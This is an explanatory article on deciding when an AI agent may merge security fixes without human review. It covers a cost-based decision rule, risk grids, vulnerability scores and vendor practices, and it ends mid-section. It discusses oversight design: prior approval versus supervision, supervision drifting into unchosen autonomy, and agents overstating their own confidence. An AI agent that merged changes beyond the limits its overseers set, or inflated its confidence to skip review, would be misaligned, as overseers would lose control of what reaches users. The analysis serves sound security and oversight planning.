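# When an AI agent may merge a security fix without human review

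## How automated patching works and why review has become the bottleneck

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something its makers never intended, such as read another person's files or take control of the machine. Developers remove it by changing the code, a change called a security patch, or fix. Until recently, people did nearly all the work of finding vulnerabilities, writing patches and reviewing one another's changes before they went into the product. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to run tools and carry out tasks over many steps, now find many of the vulnerabilities and write many of the patches.

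Chrome 149 and 150, two consecutive releases of Google's browser in 2026, fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined, according to the company post quoted in 9to5Google's *Google wants to update Chrome without a full browser restart* (2026). Chrome 153 fixed another 230 in September, as Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) records. Agents have not multiplied the number of engineers who can judge whether a fix is right, so a patch that took minutes to write may wait far longer for review. Security teams therefore have to decide whether every patch needs human review.

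### From a flaw to a running fix

A hypothetical program has a flaw in the code that opens images. The code reserves the amount of memory listed in the image file, then copies in all the bytes the file contains. If the listed amount is too small, the extra bytes overwrite neighbouring memory, and a skilled attacker can choose those bytes to make the computer run the attacker's own instructions.

An agent can find this flaw by reading the source code or by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until one makes it fail. Betz and Shah (2026), who run security work at Google Cloud, put the share of true findings from naive AI code scanning at under 7% in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*. Agents therefore try to reproduce the flaw by writing a proof-of-concept exploit, an input or script that triggers the vulnerability (here, an image file with a false size), and running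 it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a crash does no damage. If the exploit fails, the team can drop the finding before an engineer spends any time on it. Czarniak (2026) recommends this routing rule in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, on behalf of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

How much a reproduction proves depends on the oracle, the means of judging whether a test's result is correct. For the image flaw, the oracle is the crash, which is unambiguous. But if a web service shows customers each other's invoices, nothing crashes, and only someone who knows who should see which invoice can recognise the fault. Czarniak notes that in such cases an agent whose exploit fails cannot reliably tell whether the flaw is imaginary or the exploit was badly built.

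The next step is to write the patch, which for the image flaw might be a few lines that compare the two sizes before copying. In Chrome's system, one agent proposes several candidate fixes and a "critic" agent picks among them, in a loop that imitates code review between colleagues. Other agents write tests for the platforms Chrome supports. Automated checks then rebuild the program with the patch and run its regression tests to confirm that existing features still work. A good pipeline also replays the proof-of-concept exploit, which should now fail. A patch can pass all these checks and still leave the vulnerability open by another route, add a new one, or break behaviour that users want. Researchers have measured how often this happens and found that it is often enough to matter.

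Up to this point the agent has worked on a copy of the code. The product is built from the main code, a shared version that all the project's developers work from. Changes usually enter the main code through a pull request, a proposal that shows the lines removed and added, with an explanation and the test results. (GitLab calls this a merge request, and Chrome's developers call it a CL, for changelist.) In code review, another developer reads the proposal and approves it, rejects it or asks for changes. Merging adds the change to the main code. The merge gate is the automated rule that applies the team's policy on unreviewed patches by letting a change in, blocking it or sending it to a person.

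A merged fix protects users only once it runs on their machines. Software makers often release a new version to a small share of users first, then gradually to the rest. Google, for example, rolls out Chrome 153 over days or weeks. Engineers monitor crashes and error rates during the rollout and return to the previous version if something gets worse. This process can catch a patch that breaks the image viewer, because users will complain within hours, but it won't show that a patch has left the security hole open until an attacker exploits it.

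Merging a fix in an open-source project, such as the one behind Chrome, also makes it public, so attackers can read it, work out the flaw and attack users who have not yet updated. The "patch gap" is the time between a fix appearing in the source code and users installing it, as Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026) explains, and Google is piloting two security releases a week to narrow it.

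### Three ways to divide the decision

Teams can involve people at different points in the merge process. Under prior approval, often called "human in the loop", a person reads every change and must approve it before it merges. Under supervision, or "human on the loop", the agent merges by default while a person watches and can stop it or reverse its merges. Under autonomy within limits, people decide beforehand which classes of patch the agent may merge, such as minor dependency updates in internal services. Nobody reviews the individual changes in those classes, though someone may audit a sample later.

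If a patch needs prior approval and no reviewer is available, it waits and the vulnerability stays open, whereas under supervision it is merged unread. When patches arrive faster than the supervisor can read them, supervision can therefore become autonomy without the team having chosen it or set the limits it would otherwise have set.

Requiring approval before a merge is the cautious option only if waiting does little harm, and the volume of agent-written patches makes the wait long. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI*, the interviewer suggested to Marcelo Oliveira, a product executive at the code-hosting company GitHub, that if an agent can open 2,000 pull requests overnight, the bottleneck moves to review. Oliveira answered that the agent need not deliver them all at once, since GitHub groups fixes into campaigns and the customer sets the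 pace. This spreads out the review work but does not reduce it. At an assumed half hour each, 2,000 pull requests take 1,000 hours to review, or about 25 weeks of one engineer's full-time work. Czarniak describes the same pressure one step earlier, at triage, where language models produce findings much faster than engineers can sort them, and warns of burnout and alarm fatigue.

### What waiting costs

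The delay cost is the loss a team should expect from leaving a vulnerability open while its patch waits for review. Two widely quoted figures are relevant to it, but they measure different things.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant's annual report on the intrusions it investigates, estimates that the mean time to exploit was minus 7 days in 2025. This time is counted from the release of a patch, so a negative value means that exploitation begins, on average, before there is a patch to install. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus 1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

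Patching can still prevent attacks when the average exploit comes before the patch. If attackers first exploit three vulnerabilities 30 days before the patch, 4 days after it and 5 days after it, the mean is minus 7 days, yet a team that installs patches within three days escapes two of the three attacks. The average also leaves out vulnerabilities that nobody is known to have exploited. For an earlier round, which SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit* summarises, Mandiant's researchers used 246 flaws that they had tracked as exploited in the wild. The average therefore describes how soon attackers exploit a flaw if they do so at all, and a team still needs a separate estimate of whether they will. Other ways of counting give quite different results. *N-Day Vulnerability Trends*, from the security vendor Flashpoint, reports a fall from 745 days to 44 for flaws that were already public but still unpatched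 on organisations' systems.

Organisations took a median of 43 days to fully repair a vulnerability after detecting it on their systems, up from 32 days a year earlier, according to the yearly breach report from the telecommunications company Verizon. The figure covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting, as listed in a catalog kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* adds that the more than 13,000 organisations in the study had fully repaired only 26% of such flaws, down from 38%. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, writes that the security company Qualys contributed analysis of over a billion anonymised repair records.

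The volume of vulnerabilities, which grew faster than repairs, seems to explain a good part of the decline. Security Point Break (2026), a small specialist site, reports from the same study that organisations proactively repaired about 30% more vulnerability instances in 2025 than the year before, while the number of instances rose 78%, from 296 million to 527 million.

The two figures measure different periods, so adding 7 to 43 is meaningless. Neither measures code review. Most entries in the CISA catalog concern products that somebody else wrote, and the organisations in Verizon's study spent those 43 days largely on scheduling, testing and installing other people's patches. None of these sources measures how long patches wait for review, so for a company that writes its own software, the claim that review is the bottleneck rests on calculations from volume and on practitioners' reports.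 But Google takes only one to two days to triage, fix, test and release a Chrome patch, according to 9to5Google, and regards the wait for users to restart the browser as a significant contributor to the remaining risk. Faster merging would remove only a small part of the delay in a pipeline like that.

Both figures also date from before agents had changed attacks much. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) does not count 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. Delay may well do more harm now, particularly when a team's own agent has found the flaw in public code. Attackers can run similar models on the same files, so the team cannot assume that it alone knows about the flaw.

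### What current products let an agent merge

An agent that writes a fix has much less power than one that merges it, but vendors tend to call both "autonomous". CodeMender, a Google agent now available to customers in preview, has the plainest rule: no change reaches the code repository without manual approval, according to Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches*. The agent confirms a flaw with an exploit in a sandbox that the customer controls, writes a patch and has a second model judge whether the patch breaks anything else. A developer then receives the changed lines.

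Google Cloud's internal pipeline works in much the same way, although Betz and Shah call it an "autonomous remediation pipeline". Four agents reproduce the crash, trace its cause, write the fix and run the regression tests, and fixes that pass go to a human reviewer as pull requests. Betz and Shah also mention agents that correct configuration drift, meaning settings on live systems that have strayed from the security standard. Those corrections start automatically, and the account doesn't mention a reviewer. They don't involve merging code, but they can do comparable damage.

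Chrome engineers review what the agents draft. The AI coding policy of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, requires each change to involve two committers (developers with the right to approve changes), one of whom may be the author. Authors must understand any code they submit, even if a model wrote it, or they may lose their committer status. Chrome also depends on more than 2,300 outside components, which Google is moving to pipelines that update them automatically. The plan, as Help Net Security reports it, does not specify whether a person approves each update.

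GitHub leaves the decision to merge to its customers. Its Agentic Autofix reruns the detection tools and the project's own tests on each fix, and Oliveira says in the Help Net Security interview that GitHub answers for the quality of the suggestions while "customers decide what gets merged". This arrangement would allow a customer to have someone read every patch carefully, or to merge patches under a standing rule that nobody revisits. GitLab, a competing platform, describes approval before merging more directly. Its Duo agent writes a fix and runs it through the customer's checks, and developers then review the change and the results in one merge request. GitLab (2026) also promises agents more autonomy as the controls at each stage prove effective, but it doesn't specify whether that includes permission to merge.

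Google's *Combating AI-driven threats* (2026), a white paper on how the company protects its own systems, has the wording that is hardest to interpret. It describes "human-on-the-loop operations" in which agents carry out workflows independently under high-level supervision, which sounds like permission to merge. A few pages later it describes "24/7 autonomous patching workflows" that maintain "human review" and the ability to roll back. The review could come before or after the merge, and "patching" may mean installing finished updates across Google's machines rather than changing source code. In Mandiant's much stricter guidance from the same month, Czarniak would restrict agents in the build pipeline to opening pull requests, with an engineer reviewing each one before it merges.

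As of late 2026, vendors typically document a process in which a person approves AI-written source code before it is merged, and none of these companies plainly states that its agent merges such fixes unread. A team that wants to merge without review has to compare the expected cost of merging now with the cost of waiting. That comparison depends on three factors, which together form the risk triangle. Impact is the loss if a bad patch goes live, which is smaller if someone notices and reverses it. Detection probability is the chance that someone notices a merged bad patch and reverses it before it does serious harm. Confidence evidence is the test results, exploit replays, independent checks and track record that bear on whether the patch is bad.

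## The decision rule: comparing the cost of merging now with the cost of waiting

A team can estimate the expected loss in dollars from merging a patch now and from holding it for a reviewer, then choose the option with the lower loss. Most of the numbers for merging come from the risk triangle (unrelated to the insurance term for hazard, exposure and vulnerability). The estimate for waiting depends mainly on the chance that attackers will exploit the flaw in the meantime and the loss if they do.

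### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

A "90% confidence" label on a patch could refer to the probability that an attack is coming, that the patch is correct, or that the team would notice if the patch failed. A high value for one is no evidence for the others. For example, if criminals are trading an exploit that works against a login page, the team has a reason to hurry, but that doesn't show whether the agent's patch is correct.

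The rule below treats four quantities separately. The hazard, h, is the daily chance that attackers exploit the open vulnerability. The error probability, p, is the chance that a patch that has passed the automated checks is bad. The detection probability, d, is the chance that a bad patch is detected after it has merged. The reviewer catch rate, r, is the share of bad patches that a human reviewer stops before they merge.

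*Reframing Cyber Risk, Part 3* (Caponera, 2026), a blog post from the threat-intelligence vendor Dataminr, proposes a rule based on the predicted cost of a breach and "threat confidence", meaning confidence that the attack is real. If the predicted cost is above a set amount, the agent acts alone when threat confidence is high and escalates when it is low. Below that amount, it acts alone regardless of threat confidence. The rule uses threat confidence in place of the probability that the fix is sound, so during a confirmed attack the agent would apply a patch with a one-in-five chance of being bad as readily as a proven one. It would also patch minor flaws without considering that the patch could take down a major system. Caponera does warn that an ill-timed fix can cost more than the breach, and wants finance and operations executives to help set the thresholds.

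### Deriving the rule

Suppose the team merges now. With probability p the patch is bad. If it is bad, someone notices and reverses it with probability d, at a small loss l; otherwise the team suffers the large loss L. The expected cost is:

Merging now = p × [(1 − d) × L + d × l]

The expression in square brackets is the average loss from a bad patch once it has been merged.

Now suppose the team reviews first. It pays C for the reviewer's time. The vulnerability stays open for T days, and on each of them attackers exploit it with probability h, at a loss of B, so the delay cost is h × T × B. The reviewer stops a share r of the bad patches. The rest go live and do the same damage as before:

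Reviewing first = C + h × T × B + p × (1 − r) × [(1 − d) × L + d × l]

Bad patches that the reviewer would miss cost the same under both options, so they cancel out. The team should merge without review when:

p × r × [(1 − d) × L + d × l] < C + h × T × B

The left side is the loss a review is expected to prevent, and the right side is the cost of the review, including the risk of leaving the vulnerability open.

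Researchers have long used this kind of comparison to decide when software should act for someone. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Above a break-even probability, p*, opening the calendar had a higher expected value than doing nothing. LookOut could also ask the user first when the probability was too low to justify acting but too high to justify doing nothing.

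*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a rule for agents built on language models. The agent should hand a decision to a human if its probability of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of review cost to error cost. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the cut-off is 75%. The formula assumes that the human makes no mistakes and that waiting costs nothing beyond the reviewer's labour.

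*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a review rule for software that reads figures from documents, and the rule allows for reviewer error. A reading should be reviewed when its chance of being correct is below 1 − r_H − c/L, where r_H is the chance that an error remains after review, c is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error. If review is expensive or unreliable enough, this threshold drops to zero and no reading is worth reviewing. The paper says a practical version may have to include queueing delay, which can be by far the largest cost of review when a vulnerability is open.

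### Two worked cases

Both cases below are invented and assume that a reviewer catches 60% of bad patches (r = 0.6). A real team would estimate the losses from its own systems, the error probability from test evidence and track record, and the detection and catch rates from past bad patches or ones planted deliberately.

| | Dependency update on an internal service | Login fix on a payments system |
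|---|---|---|
| Error probability, p | 2% | 20% |
| Detection probability, d | 90% | 30% |
| Loss if nobody notices in time, L | $50,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Loss if someone reverses it, l | $500 | $5,000 |
| Reviewer's time, C | $100 | $800 |
| Daily chance of exploitation, h | 0.05% | 1% |
| Days of waiting, T | 3 | 2 |
| Loss if exploited, B | $200,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Loss that review would prevent | $65 | $420,180 |
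| Cost of review, including delay | $400 | $100,800 |
| Cheaper option | Merge now | Review first |

In the dependency case, an agent moves an internal service to a newer version of a library. A bad update would probably break something visible, so the average loss from one is 10% of $50,000 plus 90% of $500, or $5,450. The update has a 2% chance of being bad, and a reviewer would have a 60% chance of catching the problem, so review would prevent an expected loss of about $65. Review would cost $100 in time and $300 in delay, so the team should merge. The chance of a bad update would have to exceed about 12% before review paid for itself. Even if nobody would ever attack this service, the $100 of reviewer time would exceed the $65 that review is expected to save.

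The login fix changes how a payments system decides who a customer is. If the patch lets the wrong people in, customers may see nothing unusual, so d is only 30%. A bad patch costs $3,501,500 on average, and review would prevent an expected $420,180 of loss. That is about four times the $100,800 cost of waiting two days for review, which consists of $100,000 in exploitation risk and $800 for the reviewer.

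The team should switch to merging the login fix without human review if the agent's error probability, p, falls below about 4.8% ($100,800 divided by 60% of $3,501,500). With p still at 20%, merging also costs less than waiting once the daily chance of exploitation passes about 4.2%.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) works through a similar calculation for a robot that can question a person before it attempts a repair. The person gives a correct answer 80% of the time, an uninformative one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. When the penalty for asking is 1 unit, the robot should ask unless its own diagnosis is at least 82% likely to be right. This threshold falls to 59% at 3 units and 24% at 6, and at 10 the robot should never ask. According to the paper, the accuracy that matters is that of the agent making the decision. The same applies to p, so a team cannot take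 its error probability from a better agent's results.

Even with review, the login fix carries an expected loss of $280,120, because the reviewer would miss 40% of bad patches. That loss is nearly three times the combined cost of the review and the delay. The team would gain more by asking for better evidence, which would lower p, than by finding a faster reviewer.

### Temporary blocks

While the patch waits, a team can also reduce the danger by switching off the vulnerable feature, restricting who can reach it, or adding a firewall rule that rejects requests resembling the exploit, which is usually called virtual patching. Dark Reading's *Remediation Ballet Is a Pas de Deux of Patch and Performance* mentions virtual patching among the tools available to a central security team that can't be expected to know how a code change would affect each application.

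Suppose a block cuts the daily chance that someone exploits the login flaw from 1% to 0.1%. The delay cost falls from $100,000 to $10,000, which lowers the total cost of review from $100,800 to $10,800 and the break-even error probability from about 4.8% to about 0.5%. If a login patch has a 2% chance of being bad, the agent should merge it immediately if the system is exposed, but wait for a reviewer if the block is in place.

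For a patch that is going to review anyway, the block is worth having if it costs less than the $90,000 it saves. Its costs include the engineer's time, the legitimate customers it turns away and the chance that it breaks something. An attacker may also find a way around it, which would mean the tenfold reduction was an overestimate. A team that feels protected may put off the review, and if the two-day wait becomes twenty days, the delay again costs $100,000.

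### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most important simplification is that it treats an immediate merge as if it always ended the exposure. A patch that leaves the hole open saves no delay cost. If every bad login patch were of this type, the expected saving from merging at once would be 80% of $100,000, or $80,000. The break-even error probability would fall only slightly, from 4.8% to about 4.6%. The greater danger is that the team later closes the ticket and stops looking while attackers can still get in. The estimate of L has to include that loss.

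Multiplying h by T is also an approximation that works for short waits and small probabilities. A 5% daily chance over 43 days would come to 215%, which is impossible. The exact chance of at least one exploitation is 1 − (1 − h)^T, or about 89% in this example.

The checks may also fail together. The formula uses the same d for every bad patch, including those a reviewer has missed, but monitoring may well miss a mistake subtle enough to get past a reviewer. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) writes the chance that a flaw gets past two stages as the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the same cases are hard for both. The paper proposes measuring this overlap by dividing the rate at which a checker misses the code-writer's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws planted independently.

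If a reviewer misses 40% of planted flaws and this ratio is 1.5, the reviewer misses 60% of the agent's flaws, so r is 0.4 and the break-even for the login fix rises to about 7.2%. Between the two options, a weaker reviewer strengthens the case for merging without review, because the review delays the fix just as long but catches fewer flaws. Both options, however, leave the team worse off than it had thought. Ghanem expects human reviewers to share fewer blind spots with an agent than another model would, but warns that they lose this independence if they read the machine's verdict before forming their own.

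The formula also covers only one patch at a time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* models the expected harm from an unreviewed action as growing with the share of actions that go unreviewed, because later errors build on earlier ones. If errors did not build up this way, the best policy would be to review everything when the expected harm exceeds the cost of review, and otherwise nothing. When they do, an agent whose expected harm per action is about a third of the review cost should take 78% of its actions without review, and one whose harm is 80% of the review cost should take only 8% without review. These figures come from a conceptual model with illustrative parameters, so they don't show where a real team should set its limit. But a class of patches that is safe to merge without review at ten a week may not be safe at a thousand.

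Reviewers' time is also limited. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that a team able to do only a fixed number of reviews should choose the cases where review saves the most, and that each additional review saves no more than the one before. The login fix, where review saves $319,380 after its costs, would go near the front of most queues. Every patch sent to review also lengthens the wait for those behind it, so T depends partly on how many other patches the team sends to review.

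### Cut-offs and grids

The formula needs nine inputs, and a team will have to guess several of them. Published schemes need far fewer, and the simplest use a single confidence cut-off. Cogent, a vendor of vulnerability-management software, describes an example agent that proceeds above 95% confidence and escalates below it, in a mode where people still apply the patches. GitLab's *Agentic SAST Vulnerability Resolution* describes a similar score, which the reviewer sees alongside each AI-written fix.

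No single cut-off suits both worked cases. For merging now to be better than waiting, the chance that the patch is right must exceed about 88% for the dependency update, 95.2% for the login fix, and 99.5% for the login fix behind a temporary block. A 95% cut-off would happen to be nearly right for the login fix without the block, but it would send many harmless dependency updates to a reviewer and merge login patches that should have waited behind the block.

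A cut-off is worse still if the agent supplies its own confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight small and mid-sized language models on predictions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. They also differed widely in how sure they had to be before acting. Some usually acted at an accuracy of about 54%, while others usually escalated even at over 90%. None of the tasks involved code, and larger models may do better. The most useful result for patching came from retraining one model to calculate the expected cost. It then chose correctly almost every time if the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be, but only about 84% of the time if it had to estimate that figure itself, because its value for p was unreliable.

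Some companies use cut-offs to decide which code can merge without human review. Vercel's *58 percent of prs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes an agent that labels each change to the company's code as low or high risk, approves the low-risk changes, and leaves the rest to a person. Engineers spent about three weeks adjusting the agent's instructions before its labels were accurate enough to test with colleagues.

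*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's tool, RADAR, has merged more than 331,000 changes. For most machine-written changes, RADAR requires a low risk score from a model that predicts production incidents and a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 from a language model that reads the code. The limit on the risk score is a percentile. Bots with a clean record may merge the safest 50% of changes, other bots the safest 20%, and human authors, by default, the safest 5%. Because a percentile only ranks changes against one another, the safest half would still qualify if agents began to write worse code overall, even though those changes would be riskier than before.

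The changes that RADAR reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reverted them a third as often. RADAR selects low-risk changes, so most of that gap could come from the selection, and Adams and colleagues describe the comparison as observational. The result is good evidence that a large company can find many changes that are safe to merge without human review. It provides little evidence about security patches, which often alter the kinds of behaviour that would lead a cautious gate to exclude a change.

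A grid adds the missing dimension of impact. Zof AI's *When Should an Agent Defer?*, from a company that sells automated repair, gives one with three bands on each side:

| | Low criticality | Medium criticality | High criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Apply and log | Apply with rollback ready | One approver |
| Medium confidence | Apply with rollback ready | One approver | Escalate |
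| Low confidence | One approver | Escalate | Escalate |

Zof AI bases its confidence score on evidence such as a reproduced failure and tests that exercise the changed code. It rejects the agent's own estimate as nearly worthless. The criticality score depends on which systems the change can affect, however short the patch is. The agent controls neither score, so it cannot relabel a dangerous change to avoid review.

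This grid leaves out the cost of waiting, so a login fix always needs a person, even during an attack. If the daily chance of exploitation in the payments case rose to 5%, two days' delay would cost $500,000 and the formula would favour merging at once. A defender of the grid could answer that p and d are hardest to estimate in the systems where mistakes do the most damage, so a calculation that narrowly favours merging there deserves little trust. That objection is reasonable when the margin is narrow, but much weaker when attackers are already inside, no block is available and the reviewer is asleep.

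Ghanem's scheme does include time, as one of five criteria for how much freedom an agent gets: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and adversarial exposure. The first four correspond roughly to terms in the formula. Adversarial exposure, which covers whether an attacker can influence what the agent reads, has no term of its own, but it should raise the estimate of p. Under the scheme, generated changes to authentication code need prior approval, but an agent may deploy its own patch to production if predictable regression tests and automatic rollback are in place. A patch to a login system could fall under both rules, so a team using the scheme would have to decide in advance which one applies.

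### Scores that multiply ranks

Engineers in manufacturing and aerospace use a much older method called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They list the ways a part or process might fail and score each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, where a high detection score means the failure is hard to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team deals with the failures with the highest numbers first. In terms of the risk triangle, severity corresponds well to impact, occurrence to the error probability, and detection to the chance that a bad patch goes unnoticed.

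The product of the severity, occurrence and detection scores has no fixed meaning, because the scores are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose a team's scale gives severity 9 to a $5 million loss and severity 3 to a $5,000 loss, and gives occurrence 2 to a 1% chance of error and occurrence 7 to a 20% chance. Two patches both score 5 for detection, meaning that half of all bad patches escape notice. The first patch has severity 9 and occurrence 2, so it scores 9 × 2 × 5 = 90. The second has severity 3 and occurrence 7, so it scores 3 × 7 × 5 = 105 and looks more urgent. But the expected loss from failures that escape notice is $25,000 for the first patch and $500 for the second.

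The decision rule multiplies actual probabilities and dollar amounts, which is valid. Multiplying the ranks fails here because they compress a thousandfold difference in loss into a ratio of three to one. If each step on every scale stood for the same multiple, such as a tenfold increase, the team should add the ranks instead.

Adding scores that were not designed to be added causes errors. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) suggests scoring a network change by a weighted sum of how much it could affect, how unfamiliar it is and how much of it the tests don't cover. A familiar, fully tested change to a central system can exceed the limit solely because it could affect so much, even if it is almost certainly correct.

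Grids have a related weakness at their boundaries, where they can allow a patch with a higher expected loss than one they send for approval. Suppose a team using Zof AI's grid defines high confidence as an error probability below 5% and medium criticality as a loss between $100,000 and $1 million. The agent may apply a patch with a 4% chance of causing a $900,000 loss, which is an expected loss of $36,000. A patch with a 6% chance of causing a $150,000 loss must wait for an approver, although its expected loss is only $9,000.

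Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that risk matrices can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and that they can do worse than chance when severe events tend to be rare. Security teams may well create this pattern themselves by testing their most critical code hardest, which makes errors less likely where they would do the most damage.

Defenders of simple scores reply that the inputs to a formula are often guesses, and that a result such as $420,180 looks far more certain than it is. Zof AI uses three bands and argues that a finer division would invite false precision. A grid is also quick to apply and easy to audit, and people from finance, operations and security can argue about it without first agreeing on the daily probability of an attack. The car industry has kept the scores but stopped multiplying them. In 2019, its American and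 German trade bodies jointly published an FMEA handbook that replaced the risk priority number with a lookup table that gives severity the most weight.

The reply is persuasive about how people should use a rule day to day, but much less persuasive about how to set its boundaries. A grid relies on estimates of probability and loss even if no one has written them down. A team can use the formula to calculate a break-even error probability for each patch class, check whether the answer holds when the least certain inputs change tenfold, and give engineers a short table to apply. For the login fix, that table would need separate entries for an exposed system and one behind a temporary block, because the acceptable error probability differs almost tenfold between them.

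## Scoring impact: the harm from a bad patch and from an open vulnerability

The word "critical" can describe a vulnerability or the code that contains it. Attackers could do great damage while a critical vulnerability stays open, which is a reason to merge the fix quickly. But when the code itself is critical, a mistake in the fix could also do great damage, so there is reason to have someone review it. Both concerns apply to the login fix on the payments system, where a successful attack would cost $5 million and so would a bad patch that nobody noticed.

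In the decision rule, h is the daily chance that the open vulnerability is exploited, and B is the loss if it is. L is the loss from a bad patch that goes unnoticed, and l is the loss from one that is reversed. Several public scores help estimate h and B, but nobody publishes L and l, so a team has to work them out from its own systems.

### How urgent the vulnerability is

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains that the base score combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with how much damage an attack would do. Ease of exploitation includes whether the attacker needs an account and whether a user has to click on something. Damage covers exposed data, altered data and system outages. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over a machine without logging in typically scores 9.8.

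A vulnerability's CVSS base score is the same on a public web server as on a test machine in a locked room. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US standards agency NIST, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". It is also a poor way to choose what to fix first. A team that fixed everything scoring 7 or more would have to act on over half of all published vulnerabilities, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, and attackers will exploit only a small fraction of those.

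The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) forecasts the probability that attackers will exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days. GitHub's vulnerability database shows this probability alongside a percentile, which is the share of other flaws that are less likely to be exploited (GitHub, 2024). The decision rule should use only the probability. Attackers ignore most flaws, so a flaw can rank above 90% of the others and still have a small chance of being exploited.

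Version 5 of EPSS, due in June 2026, scored 0.633 in Empirical Security's own test of how well it ranks exploited flaws above others. The previous version scored 0.514 on the same data, and random guessing would score about 0.025. The company also says it improved calibration, which is how closely the forecast probabilities match what happens. Calibration matters more than ranking for a team that multiplies the probability by a dollar loss.

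A 30-day probability E corresponds to a constant daily probability of 1 − (1 − E)^(1/30), so an EPSS score of 10% is about 0.35% a day. This is usually too high for h, because EPSS forecasts exploitation anywhere in the world and h is the chance of an attack on one team's system. EPSS also covers only flaws with a CVE number, the identifier that a public catalogue assigns to each known vulnerability. A new flaw that an agent finds in a company's private code has no score, so the team has to estimate h from how exposed the code is and how easily the flaw can be exploited.

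If a flaw is in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, attackers have already used it somewhere, and the remaining question is whether they will reach this particular system. A flaw's absence from the catalog is much weaker evidence that attackers aren't using it, because they may be doing so before CISA adds it, as the law firm Wiley notes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*.

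In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that tells federal agencies to set repair deadlines by risk. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out its four questions:

- Is the vulnerable system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in the catalog?
- Could an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

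A software company can use the same questions for its own code. Exposure, known exploitation and automation affect h, while the degree of control affects B. According to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026), a flaw that meets at least three of the criteria has a three-day deadline. CISA tried the scheme on the vulnerabilities at one agency and found that 1% needed repair within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next system update. If a company's own flaws were similar, urgency would justify skipping review for very few patches. The cost of reviewers' time would have to justify skipping it for the rest.

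A flaw that no attacker can use may still score high on any of these scales. Reachability is whether an attacker can get to the vulnerable code. The program may never run the function that contains the flaw, or the attacker may need administrator rights that already allow everything the exploit would achieve. Czarniak warns that agents often produce working exploits for such flaws, and recommends that an engineer check reachability after an exploit succeeds in the sandbox. A tool that records which libraries a live system loads can automate part of this check.

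### A sample formula for urgency

Czarniak's guidance for Mandiant combines several of these signals into one score from 0 to 100:

Final score = (W₁ × vulnerability severity) + (W₂ × asset context) + (W₃ × threat context)

Severity is the CVSS base score multiplied by 10. Asset context runs from 25 for an internal system without sensitive data to 100 for an internet-facing system that holds customer data. Threat context is 100 if relevant attackers are exploiting the flaw, 75 if a proof-of-concept exploit exists or AI agents could easily exploit flaws of that type, and 25 if the exploit is theoretical and highly complex. The sample weights are 0.2 for severity and 0.4 each for asset context and threat context.

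A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8, on a public system that holds customer data, with a proof-of-concept exploit available, therefore scores:

0.2 × 98 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 75 = 19.6 + 40 + 30 = 89.6

The score is meant to set repair deadlines, and 89.6 would put this flaw near the front of the queue. None of the inputs describes the patch, so the score would be 89.6 whether an agent fixed the flaw by adding a single length check or by rewriting how the system grants permissions.

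Using the score to decide who may merge would cause problems. Asset context is highest for public systems with customer data, which are often the systems where a bad patch would do the most harm. Letting the agent merge high-scoring fixes alone would give it the most freedom on those systems, while requiring a reviewer for them would delay the most urgent fixes the longest.

The score is also a weighted sum, so flaws that differ in important ways can get the same score. For example, two flaws with a CVSS score of 9.8 both score 69.6, although attackers are exploiting one on an internal system with no sensitive data and the other is a theoretical weakness on a public system full of customer records. Czarniak also suggests using the EPSS percentage directly as the threat context score, but then a flaw with a 10% chance of exploitation within a month would score 10, less than the 25 he gives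 a theoretical exploit. A team that adopts the suggestion would need to rescale the percentage first.

Some products already use urgency signals in merge decisions. GitLab (2026) lets security teams block a merge, or attach a warning to it, if a vulnerability is on the known-exploited list or has an EPSS score above a chosen threshold. This is a sensible way to keep dangerous flaws out of the main code, but it doesn't show whether a fix for one of them is safe.

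### What a bad patch could damage

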